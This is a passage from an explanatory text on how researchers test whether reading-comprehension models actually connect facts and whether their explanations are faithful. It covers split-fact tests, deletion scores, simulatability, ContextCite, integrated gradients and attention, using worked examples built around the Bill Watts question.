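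Tang and colleagues tested three leading reading systems. When only exact matches counted as correct, each system failed at least one of the two sub-questions for 49.8 to 60.4 percent of the questions it answered correctly. When near matches also counted, the range was about 38 to 49 percent. Most often, as in the example, the system got the first sub-question wrong and the second right.

A wrong answer to a separate sub-question doesn't prove that the system skipped that step, because it was trained on long questions and might fail on a short one for other reasons. Correct answers to both sub-questions don't show that the system used them to answer the original question, either. Still, a person who relies on the system for two-step questions should worry if it can't name the film.

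### Splitting the supporting facts

Building a reader that avoids multi-step reasoning shows only that such a reader can succeed. Trivedi and colleagues wanted to measure how far any given reader could get in this way, including one that sees the whole passage. On the Watts question, with invented confidence scores, their test of disconnected reasoning goes like this:

1. Delete the sentence about Erik's parentage, keep everything else, and ask the question. The reader returns "May 5, 1939" with a confidence of 0.8.
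2. Put that sentence back, delete the one with Bill's birth date, and ask again. The reader returns another wrestler's birth date with a confidence of 0.3.
3. Keep the more confident answer, "May 5, 1939".
4. Compare it with the answer the reader gave for the full passage. Both are correct, so the reader could have earned this point without connecting the two facts.

If the reader had returned a wrong date in step 1, the combined answer would have been wrong, and the point would have counted towards connected reasoning. Over a whole dataset, the part of the score that depends on connecting facts is

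connected part = average of [ full − min(full, split) ]

where "full" is the reader's score on a question with the whole passage and "split" is its score for the answer kept in step 3. With more than two facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups, which for n facts makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. The reader fails to show connected reasoning on a question if any one division leaves it with the right answer.

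On HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues removed whole paragraphs because they found the sentence-level annotations too noisy. XLNet, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1, but only 17.5 of those points depended on connecting information across paragraphs. A much simpler reader got almost as many points from connecting paragraphs, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning. To check the method, they tested a reader that could use only one paragraph at a time. As expected for a reader that can't connect paragraphs, it scored nearly the same on the full and split inputs.

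A version of XLNet trained on the split inputs identified the two supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2, without ever seeing both together. A high score for finding the right evidence, like a correct answer, is therefore poor proof that a system connected the two paragraphs.

The 17.5 points, however, may understate how much of its score XLNet earned by connecting the facts. When the sentence about Erik's parentage is missing, the birth date of another Watts is a sensible guess, so a reader might connect the sentences when it has both and guess from the surname when it doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that a reader may behave differently on partial text. The other 54.4 points are what XLNet could have earned without connecting the facts, and it may have earned some of them by connecting them.

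They also made it harder to pass the test by guessing. In the new version, a reader gets credit only if it can also identify which inputs contain enough information. One question is about a country that became independent when the cold war began. The answer is India, which became independent in 1947. If the sentence dating the cold war is removed, the passage still contains a sentence about another war that began in 1950. A reader that treats the two facts separately will accept that sentence as a substitute, while one that connects them should detect that the years differ. On these inputs, XLNet trained to use disconnected reasoning could reach an F1 of only 40.7, down from 59.8 on the original test.

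### What the questions measure

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) argue in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* that this testing would be needed even if people could follow everything inside a model. They still could not explain what the model's score measured unless they knew what the questions required.

One of their examples is a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower, wanders off and goes into a forest. A system could answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" by looking for a place, because the question begins with "where". It would not need to work out who "she" is or that climbing out was an escape, although the question seems to require both. If the system were perfectly transparent, its explanation would faithfully show this shortcut and its answer would be correct, but the score would still not show whether it understands stories.

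Sugawara and colleagues borrow the requirement of substantive validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. A test meets this requirement if its questions assess the internal steps they are supposed to assess. They suggest removing a feature from the text, such as the information needed to resolve a pronoun, and seeing whether people can still answer. If people can, the question doesn't test that feature. They also suggest making some questions depend on the answers to others, and asking about fictional or counterfactual situations, where factual knowledge can't supply the answer.

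This seems right about datasets, but how the model works still matters. Questions that exclude every known shortcut may still allow some that nobody has noticed, and examining the model could reveal them.

### When the passage contradicts memory

Language models have made Sugawara and colleagues' suggestion about counterfactual text more important. SQuAD and HotpotQA have been public for years and both draw on Wikipedia, so a model's training data may include the article on Bill Watts, and perhaps the question and its answer. Sugawara and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that systems that successfully answer questions without a given passage might only have memorised knowledge specific to the dataset.

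Memorized facts also undermine the split-facts test. If the sentence about Erik's father is deleted, a model that has memorized that fact could still connect it to Bill's birth date in the passage, and the test would wrongly count this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues mention this limitation, which matters more for models that have memorized much of Wikipedia.

Changing the passage solves part of the problem. Suppose the text is changed to give Bill Watts's birth date as June 9, 1941. If a model answers with that date, it almost certainly took it from the text.

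*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a test like this on five language models, using 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. One sentence with a false answer came before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. In another version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1 percent and GPT-5.5's to 84.0. All five models were more likely to keep their own answer when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false answer for 84.6 percent of the most obscure subjects and 53.8 percent of the most popular.

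Older models seem to have relied on memory far more. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models ignored the passage about 47 percent of the time. He attributes the difference mainly to the passages. Longpre and colleagues changed only the answer, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer and made the new one implausible. If he is right, the fall from 47 percent to about 2 percent is a poor measure of how much models have improved.

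Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, also found that the result depends heavily on the wording. They tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters, giving them statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to answer with the remembered capital more often. But with the same false statement, changing only the form of the question changed how often a model did so by up to 80 percentage points according to the abstract, or 95 according to the results section. The 95-point change occurred in Qwen3-14B when a plain question was replaced with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course".

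Unrelated text also changed the models' answers. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one older model went from using the false statement 29 percent of the time to 93 percent. Some newer models used it less often, by as much as 39 percentage points. This weakness is similar to the one Jia and Liang found, though the plant-cell paragraph offers no rival answer.

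A low rate of remembered answers can also be misleading. Some of the smaller models rarely contradicted a false statement about who wrote a book, but they could not name the author without the statement either. They had no remembered answer that could conflict with the text, so their answers were not evidence of careful reading.

The studies disagree about which facts models hold on to. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability predicts a model's resistance to the passage better than its subject's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered but the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not. He suggests this is because his questions concern stable facts, such as who directed a film. If models do hold on to changeable facts, that is a problem for retrieval, because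 a current document is most useful for those facts.

The older experiments tested reading systems that few people would choose today, so their figures don't show how often current language models take shortcuts. But the questions still allow those shortcuts, and researchers still report results on HotpotQA. The 2026 experiments with false statements rule out memory as the source of an answer, but a single sentence states the false answer outright, so a model can return it without connecting separate pieces of information.

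A harder version of the Watts question would change both sentences. The text would give Erik an invented father with a different surname and an invented birth date, and leave Bill Watts's real birth date in another paragraph. Except by luck, a model could give the invented date only by using the sentence about Erik's father to find the right man.

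## How can an explanation be tested?

Researchers can test whether a reader's answer depends on a passage by changing the passage. Testing the reader's explanation is harder because they have to compare it with how the reader actually reached the answer, which nobody can observe directly. They therefore use indirect tests, such as comparing the explanation with evidence that people marked, deleting the evidence cited to see whether the answer changes, or checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the answer.

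### Agreement with what people marked

HotpotQA's scoring compares the sentences a reader returns with the supporting facts that annotators marked. Exact match is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. F1 works as it does for answers, except that it counts sentences instead of words:

precision = marked sentences returned ÷ all sentences returned

recall = marked sentences returned ÷ all marked sentences

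F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose annotators marked two sentences, and a reader returns only the one with Bill Watts's birth date. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, its F1 is 0.67, and its exact match is 0.

HotpotQA also has a joint score for the answer and the evidence. It multiplies the answer's precision by the evidence's precision, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. If the same reader answers "May 1939" instead of "May 5, 1939", the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. The joint precision is 1 × 1 = 1, the joint recall is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the joint F1 is 0.5.

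These scores can penalise an accurate explanation. The invented reader from the Watts example ignores the sentence about Erik's parentage and copies the birth date next to the other Watts. Its F1 is 0.67 if it returns only the sentence it used, but rises to 1 if it adds the one it ignored. Agreement with annotators therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and training readers to raise this score trains them to return the sentences annotators expect.

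Written explanations have the same problem. Researchers often score them with BLEU, which counts the phrases an explanation shares with one a person wrote. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe a case where the correct answer is A and the model chooses B. An explanation that argues for A will get a higher BLEU score than one that argues for B, although it cannot be the reason the model chose B.

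### Evidence that the annotators left out

Even as a measure of plausibility, agreement depends on how thoroughly people marked the text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets with human-marked rationales and points out that such rationales should be enough to support the answer but need not include all the evidence. If an article gave Bill Watts's birth date twice and the annotator marked only the first mention, a reader that returned the second would lose points for good evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence for at least part of the test data in several datasets.

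People also disagree about what counts as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' choices with the majority's. In ERASER's version of BoolQ, where the task is to answer yes/no questions about Wikipedia texts averaging about 3,600 words and punctuation marks, the average F1 was 0.62. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against much shorter texts, it was 0.87. A system that scores 0.6 on BoolQ may therefore be choosing evidence about as well as another person would.

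One remedy is to give credit for partial overlap. ERASER divides the number of words that two stretches of text share by the number they cover together, and counts them as a match if the result is above 0.5. If an annotator marks 10 words and a system returns 12, and 8 of them are the same, the result is 8/14, or 0.57, which counts as a match.

Another remedy is to annotate units smaller than sentences. Thayaparan and colleagues list R4C, a 2020 dataset, among those that refined how supporting facts are marked. Its reference explanations are graphs instead of lists of passages. For the Watts question, such a graph might connect Erik to Bill by "son of" and Bill to the date by "born on". A system would then have to state the relation between the two men instead of only returning a sentence, but it could still do so without having used that relation to find the answer.

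### A rule that scores almost as well as people

*ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended evidence scoring to about 4,000 questions in English and Chinese, some on Wikipedia passages and some from school exams. Graduate students marked the shortest stretch of text that supported each answer. The overall score is the average, across questions, of the answer score multiplied by the evidence F1.

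Multiplying the answer and evidence scores question by question rewards a system for getting both right on the same question. Suppose two systems each answer one of two questions correctly and find perfect evidence for one of them. The overall score is 50 for a system that does both on the same question, but 0 for one that finds the evidence only for the question it got wrong, although their separate averages are the same. Cui and colleagues saw a mild version of this on one set of Chinese exam questions. A change in training raised the answer score from 73.1 to 76.4 and the evidence score from 63.2 to 64.3, but the overall score fell from 50.9 to 50.7.

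The table gives the test results of the system with the best overall score on each set of questions.

| Questions | Answer | Evidence | Overall | People, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (English, Wikipedia) | 92.3 | 89.6 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| CMRC 2018 (Chinese, Wikipedia) | 88.6 | 70.6 | 63.3 | 92.6 |
| RACE+ (English, exams) | 68.1 | 42.5 | 31.3 | 84.4 |
| C3 (Chinese, exams) | 74.4 | 59.9 | 47.3 | 90.0 |

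The human scores are best read as an upper bound, because the annotators could see the correct answer, or hints about it, when they chose the evidence. Cui and colleagues say that people without that help could do much worse.

On SQuAD, the best system scored within about one point of people. It used BERT to choose an answer, and then a simple rule returned the sentence containing that answer. The rule had no access to BERT's internals and would have returned the same sentence however BERT had reached the answer, so we can't learn anything about BERT's reasons from an evidence score of 89.6. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that such text need not reflect how a model works, but say it is still informative for users. That is fair for someone like the nurse, who needs a sentence to check against the patient.

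The exam questions are harder for such rules because the answer options are usually not copied from the passage. On the RACE+ development questions, using the correct answer to choose a sentence gave an evidence score of 49.9, while always choosing the sentence that contained the marked evidence would have given 86.9. The low scores on exam questions show that the systems could not find good justifications, which is a separate failing from unfaithfulness.

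### Deleting the evidence

To find out whether a rationale influenced the answer, DeYoung and colleagues change the input and run the model again. They use two scores:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | whole passage) − p(answer | passage without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(answer | whole passage) − p(answer | rationale alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the answer it originally chose. Deleting a rationale that mattered should lower p a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If the rationale was enough to support the answer, deleting everything else should change p little, so a low sufficiency score is good, despite the name.

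The following probabilities are invented. Both readers answer "May 5, 1939" and give the two Watts sentences as their rationale, but one connects the sentences while the other only matches the surname.

| Input | Reader that connects the facts | Reader that matches the surname |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The two Watts sentences alone | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Everything except the two sentences | 0.20 | 0.10 |
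| Everything except the sentence on Erik's parentage | 0.35 | 0.89 |

For the reader that connects the facts, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. For the reader that matches the surname, they are 0.02 and 0.80. The second reader does better on both scores, although half of its rationale did not contribute to its answer. The test deletes the two sentences together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The last row of the table shows that deleting the sentence on Erik's parentage causes a drop of 0.55 for the first reader and 0.01 for the second. A tester who wants to check each step should also delete each sentence separately.

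Length can also distort the scores. A system that presents the whole passage as its rationale gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a high comprehensiveness without explaining anything. When a method gives every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues can limit the rationale to the top-scoring words, taking as many as people marked on average. They can also delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the drops, including a zero for deleting nothing. With drops of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, the average would be 2.00/6, or 0.33.

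A low comprehensiveness score doesn't prove that the rationale was irrelevant. If the passage gives the birth date twice, deleting the mention that the reader used may leave the answer unchanged, because the reader can use the other one. A language model may have the second copy in its parametric memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the two deletion scores to freely written text and explains that removing the selected sentences has a limited effect because the models can draw on this memory to write something plausible without them. Giving Bill a false birth date in the passage would avoid this problem too.

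Researchers still use deletion scores but define them in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records only whether the model's prediction changes, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 would not count if the model still gave the same answer. It also evens out the number of deleted words across types of explanation, because some types cover longer stretches of text than others. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when they have the same name.

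### The objection that cut-up text is unnatural

Deleting the most important tenth of the words in a passage leaves a text unlike the ordinary passages the model was trained on. If the model's confidence then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange input. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) raises the same problem for tests that cut off a written explanation partway through, since this can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence.

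*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the objection part of its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. By this standard, ordinary deletion tests are invalid. The remedy is to train the model on passages with parts masked, so that gaps in the text are normal input. This is a good solution for someone building a new model, but it doesn't help a hospital test one it has already bought.

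An alternative is to retrain the model on the shortened texts. DeYoung and colleagues compare their scores with ROAR, an earlier method from image recognition that retrains the model for each fraction of the input removed. But retraining has the same limitation as Kaushik and Lipton's experiments, because a retrained model may use clues that the original ignored.

*Noiser* (2025) uses a gentler form of the test, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023. This version randomly masks parts of the list of numbers that represents each word, in proportion to the word's importance score, instead of deleting whole words. It therefore reflects small differences in importance that deleting whole words ignores. This seems to answer the objection only partly, though, because a partly masked word is not an ordinary input either.

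The most practical check is to delete the same number of random words and see how far the probability falls. DeYoung and colleagues report this control for MultiRC, a dataset of questions that each depend on several sentences. They ranked words by a model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the passage. Deleting the top-ranked words lowered the probability by an average of 0.036, only slightly more than the 0.029 from deleting random words. Deleting the words chosen by LIME, a procedure that repeatedly alters the input and records which changes affect the output, lowered it by an average of 0.213.

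Yet the attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked, on MultiRC and on four of the other six datasets. Evidently, words can look right to people but hardly matter to the model. The size of LIME's advantage is less certain, because LIME finds important words by altering the input, and a deletion test favours methods that do this. Random deletion does not remove the objection completely either, since losing a name or a verb may make a sentence stranger than losing "the". Deleting whole sentences is safer than deleting words, because the remaining text can still read like a short, normal passage, as the two Watts sentences do.

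### Predicting the answer from the explanation

Simulatability is how much better an observer predicts a model's outputs when given its explanations. The observer has to predict what the model will answer, including its mistakes. For each question, Hase and colleagues compute

gain = (1 if the observer is right with the question and the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if the observer is right with the question alone, otherwise 0)

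A gain of 1 means the explanation helped, and −1 means it misled the observer.

But an explanation can help by giving away the answer. One question in Hase and colleagues' data asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. An observer can pick "exhaustion" from that sentence without learning anything about how the model chose. Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They do not consider it a fault in itself, since human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time in one of their datasets and 97 percent in the other.

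They correct for it by checking whether the observer can name the model's answer from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then average the gain within each group and take the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ · (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer is right 50 times without the explanation and 78 times with it, a gain of 0.35. For the other 20, the observer is right 12 times without it and 10 times with it, a gain of −0.10. The adjusted score is the average of the two gains, 0.125. Without the adjustment, the observer's accuracy rises from 62 to 88 percent, a gain of 0.26, which makes the explanations look about twice as useful.

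The adjustment made a large difference in the experiments. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With explanations from one model, the observer predicted 93.7 percent of the model's answers, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points, because the explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead. Explanations that people wrote scored 4.3 on this task and 14.7 on commonsense questions. The best model, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 6.7 on the first task and 10.3 on the second.

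Hase and colleagues used another language model as the observer to test thousands of answers. To check this choice, three of them took the observer's role themselves on 600 examples. Their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the language model's, at 0.29. People and models were also each better at predicting their own kind. A high score from an automatic observer is therefore weak evidence that a nurse could predict the system's answers.

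They also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings had little relation to the adjusted score. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the explanation gave away the answer, but the difference was only about 0.14 points on the commonsense questions and 0.19 on the sentence pairs. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation.

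Even after the adjustment, simulatability can reward an explanation that doesn't describe what the reader does. "Bill Watts is Erik's father" would help an observer predict "May 5, 1939" from a passage with several birth dates, and it doesn't leak the date. The surname-matching reader could give this explanation and earn a gain of 1. To expose the problem, a tester would have to keep the explanation but change the passage to make Bill Erik's uncle. The observer would then wrongly expect the reader's answer to change. Good predictions on the original passage show that the explanation is useful there, but predictions on changed passages are a much harder test of whether it describes what the reader does.

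### Do the tests agree with one another?

Recent work suggests that these tests often favour different explanations, though they should mostly agree if they all measured faithfulness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compared ways of scoring words by importance in a 70-billion-parameter language model. The method that did best on average on a comprehensiveness-type test was not the best on a sufficiency-type test. Some disagreement is reasonable because the two tests measure different things. A few words may be enough to preserve an answer even when many others also support it.

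To find out which tests are right, Zaman and Srivastava needed explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They made two altered versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they made one version treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other treat her as a lawyer, mostly through the prompt. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, so "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first version but not for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and random guessing would do this half the time.

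They tried seven tests on two models and four tasks. The tests included simulatability, several that damage a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and one that compares which input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation. None was reliably better than guessing across all the tasks and models. The most dependable test, which rewords the start of the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, beat chance significantly in five of eight cases. No test beat chance significantly on questions that need several facts, the kind closest to the Watts question.

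Some of these results look worse than they are. Simulatability favoured the faithful explanation in fewer than 8 percent of cases on every task, far below chance. But it could give each explanation only a few possible scores, so many pairs probably tied, and ties counted as failures. When the researchers scored other tests by changes in probability instead of yes/no outcomes, one test's score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on the simplest task. The altered models also did not always behave as intended, especially on an analogy task. The alterations appeared to work fairly well on questions that take several steps, so the study is still a serious warning about those.

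In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to score better on one test of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on other tests rose too. Among four tests that damage the written reasoning, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Results were more consistent when they trained on a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. This improved the other kinds of score in 24 of 30 cases and 23 of 25. The tests seem to have something in common, but a gain on one does not show a gain in faithfulness generally.

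Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, report that two tests gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations they examined. The cut-off used for one test may account for a good part of this disagreement. That test produces a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers classified only the top-scoring quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If the other test classified three quarters as faithful, the two would have to conflict on at least half of the explanations, however well their rankings agreed.

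Even a single test can give different results depending on which judge scores it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three automatic judges to assess whether the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning acknowledged a planted hint. The share judged faithful ranged from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several new measures with an outside criterion for ranking two models. Every measure showed a significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order.

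A general faithfulness score is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to use a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest the more practical approach of asking for which inputs its explanations are faithful. When the pharmacist tries the reader on leaflets with the doses reversed, she can also check whether the explanation still matches the child's age. This tests only one suspicion, on the leaflets she tries, but she would learn exactly what is wrong from a failure.

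## Can the reason be recovered from the model after it has answered?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's answer that a separate procedure produces after the model has answered. A hospital or council that already uses a reading comprehension model can add such a procedure without changing the model. The simplest procedures change the text to see how the answer changes. Others use the model's parameters or the intermediate values it computes, and the most ambitious are designed to trace the calculation from the question to the answer.

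### Removing sentences at random

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) try to find the sentences in a supplied text that cause a language model to make a particular statement. They distinguish these sentences, which explain the statement, from those that support it, which justify it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause its answer even if nothing in the text supports that answer.

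Their method, ContextCite, needs only the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

1. Keep or remove each sentence at random, with equal chances, and run the model on what remains.
2. Record the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from the sentences kept.

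The linear model has the form

log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v is 1 for a sentence that was kept and 0 for one that was removed. The weights w are the sentences' scores. Log odds suit a sum better than probabilities do, because they can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a procedure that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This is why 32 runs can be enough for a long text, such as the 98-sentence text in one of their examples.

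Suppose a text has three sentences: one on Erik Watts's parentage, one with Bill Watts's birth date, and one with another wrestler's birth date. There are only eight ways to keep or remove these sentences, so a tester can try every combination. These invented probabilities are for the answer "May 5, 1939".

| Watts sentences kept | With the third sentence | Without the third sentence |
|---|---|---|
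| Both | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Birth date only | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Parentage only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When each combination appears once, the best weight for a sentence is the average log odds with it minus the average without it. This gives 4.8 for Bill's birth date, 1.4 for the parentage and −0.1 for the other wrestler. LASSO then moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.2, the weights become 4.6, 1.2 and 0.

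The parentage score understates how much that sentence mattered, because the linear model averages two cases. Removing the parentage lowers the log odds by about 2.8 when Bill's birth date is in the text, but changes nothing when the birth date is missing. Two-step questions are prone to this because each fact may be useful only alongside the other. Even so, the parentage would score close to zero for the reader that only matches the surname.

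In tests on HotpotQA and two other datasets, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. In one HotpotQA example, the question was which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson. The two highest scores, 7.96 and 5.17, were for text about his 2011 album and text listing the bands he had worked with.

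Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several ways the method can go wrong. Repeated facts are a problem, as they are for deletion scores, because a linear model may fit badly. The researchers suggest setting aside a few shortened texts and checking whether the scores predict the results on them. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, as when "he" comes to refer to a different man. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may get no source because the model derived it from its own previous sentence. An explained answer also takes far more computation than a plain one, because it needs 32 extra runs.

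A more basic limit is that ContextCite finds the text that caused the answer but not how the reader used it. Even a perfect score, like highlighting in the drug leaflet, could be the same for a reader that matches the dose to the child's age and one that copies the last dose listed.

### Adding up gradients

A gradient, computed from inside the model, measures how quickly the probability of an answer changes as one of the model's input numbers changes. The gradient at the actual input can mislead, because a model that is already almost certain may barely respond to a small change in a word that made it certain.

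Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative input, called the baseline, and moves gradually to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the probability of the answer, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

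Suppose F = x₁ · x₂, where both inputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real input. Along the path both equal α, so the gradient for either one is also α. Its average over the path is ½, so each input gets a score of ½. The scores add up to 1, which is the whole rise in F. The scores add up to the whole rise in F for any model to which the method applies.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) used the method to find which question words mattered to three question-answering systems. The baseline was an empty question, with the passage, picture or table left in place. One system, which answered questions about pictures, correctly replied "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. The scores showed that it relied on words such as "how" and "bricks". It also replied "very" when asked how spherical the bricks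 were and how fast they were speaking.

For reading comprehension, Mudrakarta and colleagues reused Jia and Liang's added sentences. One SQuAD question asks where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. The reader ignored an added sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand, and "Australia" had a high score. When they put "Australia" into the added sentence, the reader's answer changed.

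They then examined 1,000 added sentences. Sentences that lacked a noun or adjective with a high score in the question failed to fool the reader 63 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. The scores therefore contain information about how the reader behaves, though they are far from a full account of it.

Knowing the reason can matter even when the answer is correct. Asked which nation earned the most gold medals, one system for answering questions about tables chose an operation that picks the first row, because the question contained the word "gold". The answer was right only because the table listed nations in order of rank. On altered versions of the tables, the system's accuracy fell from 33.5 to 23 percent.

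Someone who saw only "gold" highlighted would probably conclude that the system had compared medal counts. Mudrakarta and colleagues could see the mistake because this system translates each question into a short program. A reading comprehension model that copies its answer from a passage produces no program to compare with the highlighted words.

The scores also depend on the baseline. They divide up the difference between the model's output for the real question and its output for an empty one, so they reveal little when the model gives the same answer to both. Mudrakarta and colleagues left such cases out of their analysis of questions about pictures. But these may be the cases that most concern an auditor, because the system has answered without needing the question.

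The same technique can score the words of a passage. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (2020) applies it to each layer of BERT separately, on the expectation that early layers focus on question words and later ones on the part of the passage that points to the answer. The scores show how importance shifts from layer to layer, but a person still has to guess what each layer does with the words.

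### A question reduced to "did"

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score from a question, using gradients to estimate importance, and stopped before the model's answer changed. If the scores reflected importance, as people assume, the remaining words should have been the essential ones.

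In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Feng and colleagues reduced it to the single word "did". The model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Most questions shrank similarly, to an average of 2.3 words on SQuAD. Crowdworkers' F1 fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the reduced ones. They also showed little preference for the reduced questions over versions with randomly deleted words.

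Another example suggests that the model, rather than the importance scores, was often at fault. A passage says where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed, although without it nobody can tell which team the question is about. The model still gave the right answer with about the same confidence. A heat map that left "Broncos" dark would therefore have described the model accurately, even though it would have looked wrong to a person.

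Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. After they retrained the models to be less certain about reduced questions, the average reduced SQuAD question grew to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

The result doesn't prove that the model ignored everything except "did" when it saw the full question, because the objection about unnatural text applies even more strongly to a one-word question. A word's importance also changes as other words are removed. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after only one other word was removed. A single heat map therefore describes the model's response near one exact wording, but people can easily mistake it for a more general account.

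### Is attention an explanation?

Many neural readers compute attention weights anyway, so displaying them costs almost nothing. In a typical reader of the late 2010s, an encoder turned each word t into a list of numbers hₜ. An attention layer then gave each word a weight αₜ. The weights added up to 1, and the model based its output on the weighted sum

h = Σ αₜ · hₜ

Many researchers presented heat maps of attention weights as explanations of a model's answers. If most of the weight in a film review went to "waste", they took that word to be the reason the model had judged the review negative.

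*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word. The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For a model answering questions about CNN news stories, attention had an average correlation of 0.24 with gradients and 0.20 with deletion. On artificial questions that required two supporting facts, both correlations were about zero.

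The encoder is a likely cause. It read the text in both directions, so the list of numbers for each word also contained information about the words around it. A high weight on "waste" was therefore also a weight on information about the surrounding words. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.50 on the CNN questions and 0.68 on the two-fact questions.

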